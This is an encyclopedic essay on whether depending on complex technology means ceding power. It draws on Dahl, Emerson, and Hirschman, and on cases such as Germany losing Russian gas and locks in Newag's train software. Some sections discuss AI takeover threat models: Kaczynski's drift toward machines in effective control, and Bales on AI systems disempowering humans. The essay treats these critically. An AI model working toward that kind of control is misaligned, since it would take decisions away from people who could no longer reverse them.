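# Dependence on complex technology and the ceding of power

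## The question, and what "power" means in it

People in industrial societies depend on technology that almost none of them could build, repair or explain, including aircraft, railways, power grids and the medicines that keep many of them alive. Writers have asked since at least the 1860s whether this kind of dependence amounts to giving up power. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now ask the same question about machines that would make decisions as well as carry them out.

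A passenger on a long flight is an ordinary case of dependence on complex technology. She cannot fly the aircraft or repair it, and she probably could not explain correctly what keeps it in the air. For nine hours her life depends on two pilots she has never met, and on mechanics, controllers and programmers whose names she will never learn. It would be odd either to say flatly that she has given up power or to deny it. She has no say in where the aircraft goes until it lands, but by evening it will have taken her to another continent, which she could not have reached by relying on herself.

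Part of the difficulty is that "relying" can mean either reliance in general or dependence. Reliance is acting on the expectation that something will work. Dependence is reliance that can't be ended without serious loss, because the need is great and the alternatives are poor. A passenger on a transatlantic flight relies on both the aircraft and the pen she uses for the crossword. She depends only on the aircraft, because she could borrow another pen but couldn't change aircraft over the ocean.

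### Two opposed inferences

Everybody lives like the passenger to some extent, and people draw opposite conclusions from that about advanced AI.

Some people are reassured by the thought that dependence on advanced AI would be nothing new. They reason that people already stake their lives on systems nobody fully understands, and that this has not enslaved them; if anything, they can do more than their ancestors could. Bill Joy (2000) recalls a similar reply in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for *Wired*. Joy, then chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had taken his fears about intelligent machines to Danny Hillis, a designer of supercomputers. Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. He was speaking of humans merging with robots, but the same answer could easily be given about dependence. Other people told Joy "this is nothing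 new", meaning that experts had been writing about the dangers for years. That point is different and weaker, since an old worry can still be sound.

Hillis may well have been right that people would get used to it. But people can get used to losing power, so this is poor evidence that they have kept their power. Dependence on aircraft may be harmless because of particular facts about aircraft. For example, there are several airlines, and investigators can take a wreck apart. If an AI system differed in those respects, the long record of safe flying would be weak evidence that depending on the system was harmless.

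Others conclude that dependence on machines is already a form of subjection. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, Samuel Butler urged his readers to destroy every machine. If they thought this impossible, he wrote, that proved that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest". He did not think the benefits of machinery counted against his view, and his 1872 novel *Erewhon* includes the suggestion that machines "serve that they may rule".

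Taken literally, Butler's proof proves too much, because it would make insulin the master of a diabetic who cannot give it up. If the diabetic is subject to anyone, it is to whoever can cut off the supply, and his need for the drug does not show that such a person exists. Still, Butler was right that a benefit can come with a loss of power, just as a passenger can be comfortable whether or not she decides where she goes.

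### The argument from drift

The best-known attempt to connect dependence on machines with a loss of power is a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", about a future run by machines. Joy read it in the autumn of 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which quoted the passage and named its author only on the next page. Kaczynski's bombs had killed three people over 17 years and wounded many others, including a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski's acts murderous and criminally insane, but he saw some merit in the reasoning of this one passage and felt he had to face it, so he reprinted it.

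Kaczynski starts by supposing that computer scientists succeed in building machines that do everything better than people can. He then considers what happens if people let the machines decide without oversight. He does not predict that humanity would knowingly hand over its power, or that the machines would seize it. He predicts a drift, which one can set out in steps:

1. Society and its problems grow more complex while machines grow more intelligent, until machine-made decisions bring better results than human ones.
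2. Because the results are better, people let machines make more and more of their decisions.
3. Eventually the decisions that keep the system running are so complex that human beings cannot make them intelligently.
4. By then people depend on the machines so heavily that turning them off "would amount to suicide".
5. People therefore have no practical choice but to accept what the machines decide, and the machines are in effective control.

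The argument is persuasive largely because no one in it does anything foolish. Joy made a similar point about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, where he feared that "a sequence of small, individually sensible advances" would add up to great power and great danger. Someone who objects to the end state has trouble identifying which step to oppose. But people don't always delegate to get better results. Voters would probably not hand an election to a panel of experts, even if they thought the experts would choose better, because they care about doing the choosing. Better results are most likely to lead to delegation in matters like navigation, where hardly anyone minds who decides as long as the ship arrives.

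The comparison with aircraft is weaker for the claim about complexity, because pilots can make the decisions that passengers cannot. Presumably no single person understands everything in a modern airliner either, and the industry manages by dividing the knowledge among many people. Kaczynski's argument therefore works only if no group of people, however they split up the work, could make the decisions well. E. M. Forster had imagined something close to this in his story *The Machine Stops* (1909), in which each attendant knows a portion of the instructions for a world-wide Machine, nobody understands the whole, and people put up with one defect after another until the Machine fails and they die.

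The last two steps are the most open to dispute. A system isn't in control just because switching it off would be ruinous. If a country turned off its power grid and left it off, a great many people would die, but the grid doesn't govern anybody, because it doesn't decide anything. The harm of switching a system off matters only if people have also delegated decisions to it. Kaczynski also writes as though people could only accept everything or turn everything off, when they might instead reverse one decision, replace one component, or run the old method alongside the new one for a while. If they can do such things, the threat of suicide never arises. He has a partial answer, which is that people who can no longer make the decisions intelligently may also be unable to tell which ones to reverse. Whether this answer works depends on whether checking a decision is easier than making it. Checking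 is often easier, as it is with a sudoku, but it isn't guaranteed to be.

Kaczynski also considers the case in which people do keep control of the machines. He thinks a tiny elite would then run the large systems, and the rest of humanity, whose work nobody would need any longer, would live at the elite's mercy. An ordinary person in this second future depends on the machines about as deeply as in the first. The two futures differ in who, if anyone, holds power as a result, and the phrase "effective control" is too loose to capture that difference.

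### Power-to and power-over

Political theorists have long used "power" in two senses. Power-to is the capacity to bring about what one wants. Thomas Hobbes used the word this way when he described a person's power as the present means to some future apparent good, and Hanna Pitkin supported this sense by noting that the word is related to the French *pouvoir* and the Latin *potere*, both meaning "to be able". Power-over is the capacity to get others to do what they otherwise would not.

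The usual starting point for power-over is the political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, which appeared in 1957. Dahl pictures a man on a street corner who silently "commands" all the drivers to keep to the right. They do keep to the right, and anyone would think him mad if he claimed the credit. A policeman who waves the traffic off its normal course really does have power over the drivers, because they turn when they would otherwise have gone straight on. Dahl turns the contrast into a measure. Let $w$ be something that A does and $x$ a response by B. The amount of A's power over B, with respect to that response and by that means, is

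$$M = P(x \mid w) - P(x \mid \text{not } w)$$

that is, the difference A's act makes to the chance of B's response. Dahl's example is a student called Jones, who has about one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl politely asks him to read it and the chance stays at one in a hundred, $M$ is zero. If Dahl threatens to fail him and the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, $M$ is 0.98.

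Dahl thinks that saying A has power over B tells us little unless we also say what the power rests on, how A uses it, how strong it is and which of B's responses it covers. An aircraft captain, for example, has a good deal of power over a passenger, but over very few of her actions. He can get her to fasten her seat belt but not to change her vote.

By itself, the formula would also count a thunderstorm as having power over drivers. The storm comes before their response, has a physical connection with them, and makes them much more likely to pull over. Dahl excludes storms by defining power as a relation among people, including groups, offices and governments. He acknowledges that everyday speech uses the word more broadly, but thinks relations among people are enough to study. He therefore leaves open whether a machine could ever have power over anyone. An aircraft seems to belong with the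 storm. A machine that chose between courses of action, partly based on how people would respond, would be much closer to the policeman.

Theorists disagree about how the two senses are related. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005), some treat power-over as one kind of power-to, namely the capacity to impose one's will on others, while Pitkin and others think the two are different concepts that no single account should merge. The question about dependence does not require settling this disagreement, because on either view a person can gain power-to without gaining power over anybody.

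For example, suppose a laboratory develops a vaccine against a disease that used to keep people at home every winter. The laboratory gains power-to, in the form of money and the means to start its next project. The people who take the vaccine also gain power-to, since they can now work and travel in January. Nobody has to lose anything. Now suppose the laboratory is the only maker and threatens to withhold the vaccine from a country unless its government changes a law. If the threat would work, the laboratory has power over the government. The vaccine is the same in both cases, but power-over, unlike power-to, always involves someone who is subject to it.

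Being subject to someone's power need not be bad. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides the team's training and positions with the players' consent and for their good. The coach has power over the players without disempowering them. Bales calls illegitimate power over someone domination, and this is the only kind he says always disempowers the person subject to it.

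Bales uses the distinction to expose a fallacy in the argument that AI systems will gain power, that one party's gain in power is another's loss, and that humans will therefore lose power. The argument changes the meaning of "power" partway through. The usual reasons for expecting AI systems to acquire power concern power-to (money or technology, for example, is useful for almost any goal), and one party can gain power-to without anyone else losing anything, as his example of a cure for cancer shows. Bales concludes that anyone who fears for humans has to show how AI systems' gain in power-to would lead to a loss for people. He does not conclude that humans are safe.

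The same mistake affects both inferences about everyday technology. Those who find the precedent reassuring are right that aircraft and medicines have enormously increased what people can do, but it does not follow that nobody has gained power over the people who use them. Butler saw that people could not do without machines and assumed that something had therefore become their master.

### Control, and when someone has ceded it

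People can also lose power without anyone gaining power over anyone else. Bales mentions, but sets aside, the possibility that people will use AI in so many places that the world becomes too complex for them to understand and meaningfully shape. This is probably the most plausible reading of the drift Kaczynski describes, and "control" is the natural word for what people would lose.

The question about dependence requires distinguishing "control" from "power", though Dahl asks to use the two words interchangeably. Control is the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, including the ability to change them. In *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, William Riker sets out the related idea that someone whose own action cannot narrow the range of outcomes in a situation has no control over what happens. The passenger narrowed the range greatly when she bought a ticket to Lisbon. Once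 in the air, she can no longer change the goal, and if she learns halfway that her sister is ill in Dublin, she will still go to Lisbon. A society could be in that position for much longer than a nine-hour flight. Its machines might keep delivering, on time, what people had asked for a generation earlier, and nobody would be in control of the result.

This suggests a working definition. To cede power is to let another party or system decide matters that one can no longer take back without unacceptable harm or difficulty. This includes power ceded by gradual drift, without anyone intending it, and power ceded to something other than a person. Ceding power can be wise, as when a patient under anaesthetic gives a surgeon power over her body for two hours. "Unacceptable" is vague, and the answer can depend on whose harm or difficulty one counts. A single passenger cannot take back control in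 mid-air, but a government can take it back on behalf of all passengers by grounding the fleet.

By this definition the passenger has ceded power over a few matters for a few hours. Five features of her situation seem to keep it from being worse. First, she has alternatives, at least before her next trip, when she can choose another airline or a train. Second, the dependence is mutual, since the airline needs her fare, whereas Kaczynski's superfluous masses had nothing that anyone needed. Third, the aircraft is opaque to her, meaning that she cannot know how it produces its results, but it is not opaque to the engineers who inspect it. Fourth, people can override its automatic systems, meaning that they can stop, correct or replace a decision against the course it would have taken. Fifth, there is limited discretion, which is an agent's ability to use her dependence as it pleases. A gearbox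 has none, while a captain has some, within rules that other people enforce, and a machine that made its own choices might have some as well.

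## How dependence gives power: need, alternatives and the cost of leaving

If an airline demanded a passenger's vote in return for a seat, she would book with another airline. But if her sister were dying in Dublin, and no other airline and no ferry went there, she might consider it. The aircraft is the same in both cases, but the airline has more power over her in the second because she needs the seat more and has no good alternative. In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the American sociologist Richard Emerson based a theory of power on these two factors, need and alternatives.

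### Emerson's theory

Emerson disliked the habit of calling someone powerful without saying over whom. A man may order one acquaintance about and take orders from another, so Emerson treated power as a property of the relation between two actors, each of which can be a person or a group. His theory goes in steps:

1. A depends on B if B's actions help A to reach something A wants.
2. A's dependence on B, written $D_{AB}$, rises with A's "motivational investment" in those goals, which means roughly how much A wants them. It falls with the availability of the same goals outside the relation. Alternatives have costs of their own, such as the longer journey to a different job, and these count too.
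3. B's power over A, written $P_{BA}$, is the amount of resistance from A that B could overcome. B may never make a demand, in which case nobody will observe the power, but Emerson thinks it exists all the same.
4. B's power rests on A's dependence and equals it:

$$P_{BA} = D_{AB}$$

5. The same holds in the other direction, so A's power over B equals B's dependence on A.

Unlike Dahl's measure, this equation can't be used to calculate a figure. Emerson says whether need and availability each increase or decrease dependence, but leaves how they combine to be determined by experiment.

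Dependence comes from both need and a lack of alternatives, and one can exist without the other. People need air more than anything else, yet nobody gains power by supplying it, because it is everywhere. Emerson suspected that availability strongly influences what people value, even when they believe they are judging importance. He asks whether a baseball team values its pitcher above its centre fielder because pitching matters more or because good pitchers are harder to find, and he favours the second answer. Arguments about dependence on machines, including Butler's, tend to dwell on need, but judging dependence also requires knowing what alternatives people have.

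Power of this kind can also reach well beyond the thing that someone depends on. In one of Emerson's examples, a person who relies on someone else for love and respect follows them into crime. Likewise, a neighbour that sells a country its fuel may make demands about that country's foreign policy.

If B has the upper hand, the relation can become more equal in exactly four ways, because there are two parties and two things that fix the dependence of each. Emerson mentions a home builder who needs a loan, and the case serves for all four:

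1. The builder comes to want the house less, and puts it off.
2. The builder finds other lenders.
3. The lender comes to want more of what the builder can give. Emerson thinks people usually bring this about by granting status, which may mean money but often means prestige, since prestige costs little to give.
4. The lender loses its own alternatives, typically because the builders band together and negotiate as one. Emerson reads Marx's appeal to the workers of the world as a call for this.

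The first two make the builder less dependent, while the other two make the lender more dependent. Emerson distinguishes all four from what he calls cost reduction, in which the weaker party changes its values so that giving in hurts less. This relieves the pain of one demand but leaves the weaker party just as exposed to the next. Hillis expected people to get used to the changes, which would be cost reduction.

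Power can shift without anyone intending it. Emerson imagines two children who have only each other to play with and take turns at everything. Then a third child moves into the neighbourhood and befriends one of them. The other child has done nothing and wants nothing new, but her friend now needs her less. Emerson predicts that the friend will slowly come to dominate their games.

He offers two experiments on groups as evidence but reports them very briefly. Members conformed more when they had invested more in the group, and less when other groups accepted them. These results fit both halves of his definition, although conforming to one's friends is very different from obeying a power company.

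Emerson's actors, like Dahl's, are people and groups, so any power that comes from a householder's dependence on the grid belongs to the people who run the grid or set its rules.

### What leaving costs

An invented example shows how need and alternatives turn into a number. Suppose that a hospital gets its electricity over one line from one company, and the company cuts it off. For the first 3 days the hospital runs on generators, at an extra cost of 10 units a day. After that it has to close its operating theatres and send patients elsewhere, and it loses 70 units a day until a new connection opens on day 60. In all it loses

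$$3 \times 10 + 57 \times 70 = 4{,}020$$

A second hospital is identical except that it already has a second line from another company, whose power costs 5 units a day more. It switches at once and loses $60 \times 5 = 300$ units over the same 60 days.

In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye call this the difference between sensitivity and vulnerability. Sensitivity is how much people lose from an outside change before they adjust to it. Vulnerability is how much they still lose after adjusting as well as they can. If both hospitals let their generators start and did nothing else, each would lose 10 units a day, so they are equally sensitive. But the first hospital is more than 13 times as vulnerable as the second.

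Vulnerability is the number that matters for power because it measures the cost of leaving, which is what a dependent party loses when it ends the relation and turns to its best alternative. That loss limits what the company can demand. If the company threatens to cut off the first hospital unless it pays 1,000 units, and the hospital believes the threat, the hospital is better off paying. The second hospital would refuse to pay more than 300. This holds even if neither company ever cuts anyone off. The spare line can therefore protect the second hospital without carrying any current, as long as the first company knows it is there.

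Losses in the first days of a cutoff are a poor guide to the total. After three days the first hospital has lost 30 units, less than one percent of its eventual loss. If the company had to announce the cutoff 60 days ahead, the first hospital could have its new connection ready in time and would lose little beyond the price of building it.

### Germany without Russian gas

Germany had an experience similar to the hospital's in 2022, and economists had made firm predictions beforehand. Gas supplied a little over a quarter of the country's primary energy, and about 55 percent of that gas came from Russia. Germany could replace Russian oil and coal fairly easily, but gas was harder because it came by pipeline and Germany had no terminal for unloading liquefied gas from ships. After Russia invaded Ukraine that February, Germans argued fiercely about what would happen if the gas stopped.

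Much of the argument was about the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily users replace one input with others when its relative price rises. An elasticity of 0.05 is very low: if gas becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to everything else, users cut the ratio of gas to other inputs by only about half a percent. An elasticity of zero means that inputs must be used in fixed proportions, so a baker who needs one sachet of yeast for every loaf and loses a fifth of his yeast also loses a fifth of his bread, however little the yeast used to cost.

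Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, show how much hangs on whether the elasticity is zero or merely very small. They treat the economy as producing output $Y$ from gas $G$ and everything else $X$:

$$Y = \left(\alpha^{1/\sigma} G^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma} + (1-\alpha)^{1/\sigma} X^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\right)^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the elasticity and $\alpha$ is the weight of gas in production, which they set at 1 percent because Germany spent about that share of its total expenditure on gas. If the gas supply falls by 20 percent and $\sigma$ is zero, output also falls by 20 percent, since a fifth of the workers and machines have no gas to work with. If $\sigma$ is 0.05, output falls by 2.7 percent. If $\sigma$ is 1, which nobody thought realistic, it falls by 0.2 percent. Even users with very little flexibility therefore escape most of the damage,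 because gas is a small part of production and a little flexibility keeps the shortage from holding up everything else. With a weight of 2 percent, the loss at $\sigma = 0.05$ would be 4.5 percent.

Rüdiger Bachmann and eight co-authors, including Moll and Schularick, published their forecast on 7 March 2022 in a paper known as *What if?* They used a much larger model, with 40 countries and 30 industries trading with one another, and concluded that a cutoff would reduce German output by 1 to 3 percent in the first year, compared with no cutoff. The model's highest figure was 2.3 percent, which they rounded up to 3 because the model left out some effects. For example, falling consumption can put people out of work, reducing consumption further.

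Other forecasts were far gloomier. Studies funded by trade unions and business associations put the loss at 6 to 12 percent. Michael Hüther, head of an industry-funded institute, warned of 2.5 to 3 million more people out of work. The chief executive of the chemical company BASF asked whether Germans wanted "to destroy our entire economy". Many people feared that a gas shortage would lead to shortages of glass, then bottles, then medicines. Chancellor Olaf Scholz said on television that it was irresponsible to rely on mathematical models that didn't really work.

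In June 2022 Russia cut the flow of gas through the Nord Stream 1 pipeline to 40 percent, then to about 20 percent, and on 31 August it stopped the flow altogether. Four weeks later explosions wrecked the pipeline. Moll and colleagues compare July 2022 to March 2023 with the same months in the three years before. Germany lost Russian gas equal to 41 percent of its usual consumption. Extra imports from other countries, including Norway, Algeria and the United States, supplied 33 percent of usual consumption, and Germans burned 20 percent less gas than usual. These gains exceed the loss because Germany also put about 10 percent of usual consumption into storage. Industry reduced its use by 26 percent and households by 17 percent.

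German output grew by about 2 percent in 2022 as a whole, though it shrank by 0.4 percent in the last quarter and then stayed flat. Production in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals and glass fell by close to 20 percent, but production in the rest of industry declined only slightly, so the losses did not cascade through the economy.

One reason is that factories did not have to replace gas to do without it. Making ammonia takes a great deal of gas, but a company that can no longer afford to make it may be able to import it. An engineer may be right that the process can run only on gas, but the economy can still use less gas if companies import the product. Time also helped, because nobody can switch a glass furnace from gas to oil overnight, but at least one German firm did so when it had longer.

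Two of this retrospective's three writers were judging their own forecast, so readers should allow for bias. Even on a cautious reading, though, their forecast holds up better than their critics' did. The growth figures alone can't confirm a loss of 1 to 3 percent, because nobody knows how Germany would have fared with the gas. But they all but rule out a loss of 12 percent, because Germany would then have had to grow by about 12 percent without the cutoff, which is absurd. Tarek Hassan (2023), in his *Discussion of The Power of Substitution by Moll, Schularick, and Zachmann*, agreed that the forecast had been right, and described the cutoff as perhaps a major shock for BASF but not for the economy as a whole.

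Hassan added that good policy was key, because forecasts like these assume that people still have a reason to save gas. According to Brookings' summary, *The power of substitution* (2023), the German government sent households and businesses fixed payments based on their past gas use instead of capping the price. Someone who turned the heating down kept the payment and also spent less on gas. A country with the same pipelines and factories but a worse policy would have faced a higher cost of leaving. The cost of leaving therefore depends on policy as well as technology, and a government can change it within months.

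The German case supports Emerson's view that we can learn little from need alone. The 55 percent figure measured need, and people who reasoned from it expected ruin. Germany avoided ruin because alternatives were available, both other sellers and other ways of doing things.

His equation also leaves out what the dependent party believes about the cost of leaving. The German government kept buying Russian gas because it feared economic catastrophe, and many people thought that fear of a cutoff also weakened its support for Ukraine. If so, Russia's power over Germany in the spring of 2022 came from what Germans believed about the cost of leaving, and many of them believed it to be several times what it turned out to be. Moll and colleagues calculate that Germany could have stopped buying at the end of March and still ended the next winter with its gas stores about 25 percent full. (They were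 actually about 65 percent full.) A supplier can therefore have more power than its customer's actual dependence warrants, as long as nobody tests that dependence.

A supplier has power over a customer only while the customer still has something to lose. By September 2022 Russia had already cut off Germany's gas, so it had much less left to threaten. A supplier therefore has a reason to cut deliveries gradually, as Russia did that summer, although this also gives the customer time to adjust.

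### Breakdown and withholding

On 28 April 2025 the electricity grid of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed within seconds. Voltage had risen too high, generators disconnected to prevent damage, and each disconnection pushed the voltage up further. Tens of millions of people lost power, many of them until late that night. They depended heavily on electricity, yet nobody could demand their obedience in return for restoring it. Some people may have run the grid badly, but nobody was using the blackout to get anything.

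A person who depends on a system may lose as much when it breaks down by accident as when a supplier who could provide it chooses not to. But withholding it, or threatening to, gives the supplier power over her, because the supplier can offer to stop.

This is a difficulty for the claim that power equals dependence. Emerson does assume that each party can to some degree grant or deny what the other wants, so he would hardly have seen a master behind the blackout. But "to some degree" hides a good deal of variation. Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik, who applied similar ideas to organisations in 1978, listed discretion separately, as one of three things that determine how far one organisation depends on another. The other two are the importance of the resource and the lack of alternatives. Ozan Jaquette, in his lecture notes *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson's Theory of Power*,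 illustrates discretion with an electric company. Every organisation needs electricity, but the company cannot simply refuse to sell it to one of them. It seems better, then, to treat dependence as a ceiling on the supplier's power:

$$P_{BA} \leq D_{AB}$$

The more freely a supplier can refuse service, the more power it gets from a customer's dependence. If the law requires an electric company to serve everyone, a hospital still needs electricity, but the company loses most of its power over the hospital.

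The two dangers also call for different precautions. Having two lines from the same company protects a hospital if a tree falls on one of them, but the company can still cut off both. A contract can forbid the company to do that, though it won't help if a tree brings down a line.

It isn't always obvious which of the two has happened. In Poland, Impuls trains stopped working after independent workshops had serviced them, and the workshops could not restart them. According to the rail news site RailTarget, more than half of one regional operator's Impuls trains went out of service, and the operator had to change its timetable and find replacements. One workshop, SPS, faced a penalty of several thousand złoty per day of delay. Newag, the manufacturer, said that a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but the 20,000 pages of documentation did not mention one. SPS hired Dragon Sector, a group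 of ethical hackers, to find the cause.

The hackers said that the trains' software contained locks. According to Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów* (2026), they found one that disabled a train that had stood still for too many days, and another that used satellite positioning to recognise the workshops of Newag's competitors. Newag denies programming its trains to punish anyone for using another workshop. In a chronology of the affair, Newag (2025) says it cannot answer for faults caused by hackers who interfered with the control system without permission, and accuses them of endangering passengers. This is hard to reconcile with Michał Woźniak's *Newag admits*, which reports that the company conceded at the opening of a court case in Warsaw in August 2024 that the hackers had not modified the software.

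No court appears to have settled who is right. Newag is suing SPS and members of Dragon Sector in two cities. In Warsaw it wants more than 6.4 million złoty for breach of copyright and unfair competition, and in Gdańsk more than 5.1 million, largely for damage to its reputation. In March 2026 Spider's Web described both cases as ongoing and mentioned no judgment in either. The Polish competition authority has also opened an inquiry into Newag's practices.

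If the hackers are right, the case shows a way of gaining power that is not obvious from the airline or the gas pipeline. The operator already had its trains, so the maker apparently had nothing left to withhold, and SPS was willing and able to do the work in place of the maker's own workshops. A lock of the kind the hackers describe would destroy that alternative and so raise the operator's cost of leaving, reversing Emerson's second balancing operation. It would also let the maker keep its discretion long after the sale, which is easy with software but difficult with a steam engine. If Newag is right, nobody exercised any such power and the operator suffered a string of breakdowns, which would have looked the same to passengers.

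Software that runs on the supplier's own computers gives the supplier still more discretion, since it can end access without touching anything the customer owns. Cursor, a programming tool, let developers choose among AI models from several companies, including OpenAI. In August 2026 Elon Musk's company SpaceX bought Cursor for $60 billion. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November and would not supply it with future ones. OpenAI said Musk's companies had violated contracts before, and it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. Its contract with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of owner.

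The developers who used Cursor had no part in the quarrel, but OpenAI acknowledged that its decision would affect them most. Their cost of leaving was probably modest. They had 76 days' notice, which OpenAI said was the most the contract allowed. The analyst firm IDC pointed out in *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that they could still use the supported OpenAI models in Cursor through their own accounts. Cursor also already offered a rival model, Grok 4.5, on every plan, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026). Developers who wanted to use OpenAI's next model, Astra, in Cursor were worse off, because it would not be available there.

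When the 12 November cutoff date came, OpenAI extended the access without naming a new date, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. According to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), OpenAI's models will stay in the tool, now called Grok Build, and more developers and businesses will get access to Astra. The agreement also includes stronger protections governing how people may use the models and what the models produce.

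OpenAI's August notice did not set out any terms that SpaceX could meet to keep the models, so we cannot conclude that OpenAI got what it wanted by threatening to withhold them. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* (2026) adds that OpenAI has given no reason for changing its mind, and repeats a guess that it did not want to lose so popular an outlet before selling shares to the public. If so, the dependence ran both ways. Outsiders cannot apply Dahl's measure here, because they do not know how likely SpaceX was to accept those protections without the notice. The episode does show that OpenAI was free to decide to withhold the models and then reverse that decision, while the developers waited to hear.

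### One system or a whole class

Whether people can replace something depends on how much of the system they lose. If an airline goes bankrupt, its passengers can fly with others, but no other airline could help if all aircraft stopped flying. If a power station fails, other stations usually make up the difference before anyone at home notices, but a country that lost electricity altogether would have nothing else that did the same work. The hospital with two power lines was much safer than the hospital with one, but in the Madrid blackout of 28 April 2025 both of its lines would have gone dead together, and it would have had to run on generators.

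The German experience is reassuring mainly about the loss of one supplier. Germany replaced most of the lost Russian gas with gas from elsewhere, so Germans had to reduce their consumption by only about 20 percent. Without new sellers, the cut would have been around 40 percent. With the same elasticity of 0.05, the formula above then gives a loss of output of about 24 percent instead of 2.7, almost nine times as large for twice the cut. With no gas, it gives no output for any elasticity up to 1. These figures are not forecasts, because people become more flexible when they have time, and a Germany without gas would eventually heat its houses in some other way. But they do show why the good outcome of 2022 can't simply be scaled up to larger cuts.

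Moll and colleagues stress that substitution becomes easier at larger scales, by which they mean larger groups of users. A whole economy can adapt in more ways than a single factory can, because it can import ammonia or make less of it. But substitution becomes harder when the thing lost is larger, because fewer alternatives remain. A society that lost all its electricity would be a very large user losing a very large thing, and the lack of alternatives would probably far outweigh the advantage of its size.

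Dependence on a whole class of technology does not necessarily give anyone power, however. People in rich countries could not do without electricity, but ordinarily no single company or official can switch it all off and set terms for restoring it. Many companies generate it, and any one that refused to sell would mostly lose business. An agent has that kind of power only if it can withhold the whole class. The suppliers might form a cartel, which would be Emerson's fourth operation carried out by the stronger side. A government might take control of all of them, or they might all depend on one company further up the supply chain.

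That last possibility is easy to miss, because customers count only the suppliers they can see. Newag, arguing that the hackers had put the railways in danger, said that other manufacturers install the same controllers in their trains. Newag was making a point about safety, but an operator that fell out with it and bought its next trains from a competitor might still depend on the same controller maker.

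## Interdependence: what the other side needs in return

The company that makes the trains' controllers also needs the railways' orders, and it would lose those orders if a quarrel stopped the trains. Emerson measured dependence in both directions because a supplier that would suffer from a break with its customer has a motive to avoid one.

How far that motive goes depends on how much each side would lose. Suppose a fishing village sells its whole catch to one cannery. If they stopped trading for a season, the village would lose 100 units, even after selling what fish it could elsewhere. The cannery would lose only 10, because it buys from many villages. If the cannery threatens to stop buying unless it gets a price cut worth 30 units, the village does better to accept and lose 30 than to refuse and lose 100. If the village threatens to stop selling unless it gets 30 units more for its fish,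 the cannery does better to refuse and lose 10. Each depends on the other, but only the cannery can gain 30 units by threatening to stop trading.

Threats are also risky for whoever makes them. Let $d$ be the value of the demand, $L$ the cannery's loss if it has to stop buying, and $p$ the chance that the village gives in. If the cannery would really carry out its threat, making the threat pays on average when

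$$p\,d > (1-p)\,L, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{L}{d+L}$$

If the cannery demands 30 and would lose 10 by carrying out its threat, the threat is worthwhile only if the cannery thinks the village is more than 25 percent likely to give in. If it had no other suppliers and would lose 100, it would have to be about 77 percent sure. Mutual dependence therefore restrains the cannery, but it leaves the village as dependent as before. The restraint can also fail if the cannery misjudges the villagers' pride, because it will then carry out its threat and both sides will lose 100. If each side would lose only 10 by walking away, they would have less to fear from each other's mistakes.

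### Trade as an instrument of power

The economist Albert Hirschman found the cannery's advantage in trade between countries. His *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) describes two ways trade can make a country more powerful. The "supply effect" comes from the goods themselves, because a country that imports and stores metal or grain is better prepared for war. Barry Eichengreen, writing on interest.co.nz, sees the same motive today in governments that stockpile rare earths and move their trade towards friendly countries. The "influence effect" comes from the other side's need for the trade. A government that can interrupt the trade, and would suffer less than its partner if it did, can ask for things that have nothing to do with trade.

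Hirschman considered how a government would get the most influence out of a given amount of trade. It would choose small partners, since trade worth 60 units is 60 percent of the total for a country that trades 100 but 2 percent for one that trades 3,000. It would buy things the partner could not easily sell elsewhere, and pay well for them so that the seller had more to lose by leaving. It would also let groups form in the partner country, such as exporters and their workers, who lived off the trade and would press their own government to stay on good terms.

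German trade with south-eastern Europe in the 1930s fitted this description. By 1938 more than half of Bulgaria's foreign trade was with Germany, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2 percent of Germany's. Germany may not have planned this to gain influence. It was also short of foreign currency, which was reason enough to buy from countries that accepted German goods in payment. Bulgaria was equally exposed whatever Germany's motive was.

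To measure such exposure, Hirschman used an index of concentration. If $s_i$ is the share of a country's trade that goes to partner $i$, the index is

$$C = 100\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

A country with a single trading partner scores 100, and one with ten equal partners scores about 32. A country that does 60 percent of its trade with one partner and 5 percent with each of eight others scores about 62. The index doesn't measure how easily one partner could replace another, so it can understate the dependence of a country whose ten partners all ship their goods through the same canal.

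Hirschman proposed taking the power to interrupt trade away from individual governments. This would have limited Germany much as a duty to serve everyone limits an electric company.

In *Beyond asymmetry*, first published in 1978, Hirschman criticised his younger self for stopping at the imbalance and not asking what it would lead the weaker country to do. A dependent country thinks about its dependence all the time, while the dominant country mostly thinks about other things because the relation matters little to it. The villagers talk about the cannery every evening, while its directors might not know where the village is. The weaker side therefore tends to work harder to end the dependence than the stronger side does to preserve it. This advantage helps only if the weaker side can find another buyer.

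### Hubs, chokepoints and surveillance

Hirschman's theory concerned pairs of countries. But a bank in Tehran that wants to pay a bank in Seoul also depends on the network that carries payment messages between them. Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* that such networks give some states a kind of power that Hirschman's theory cannot explain.

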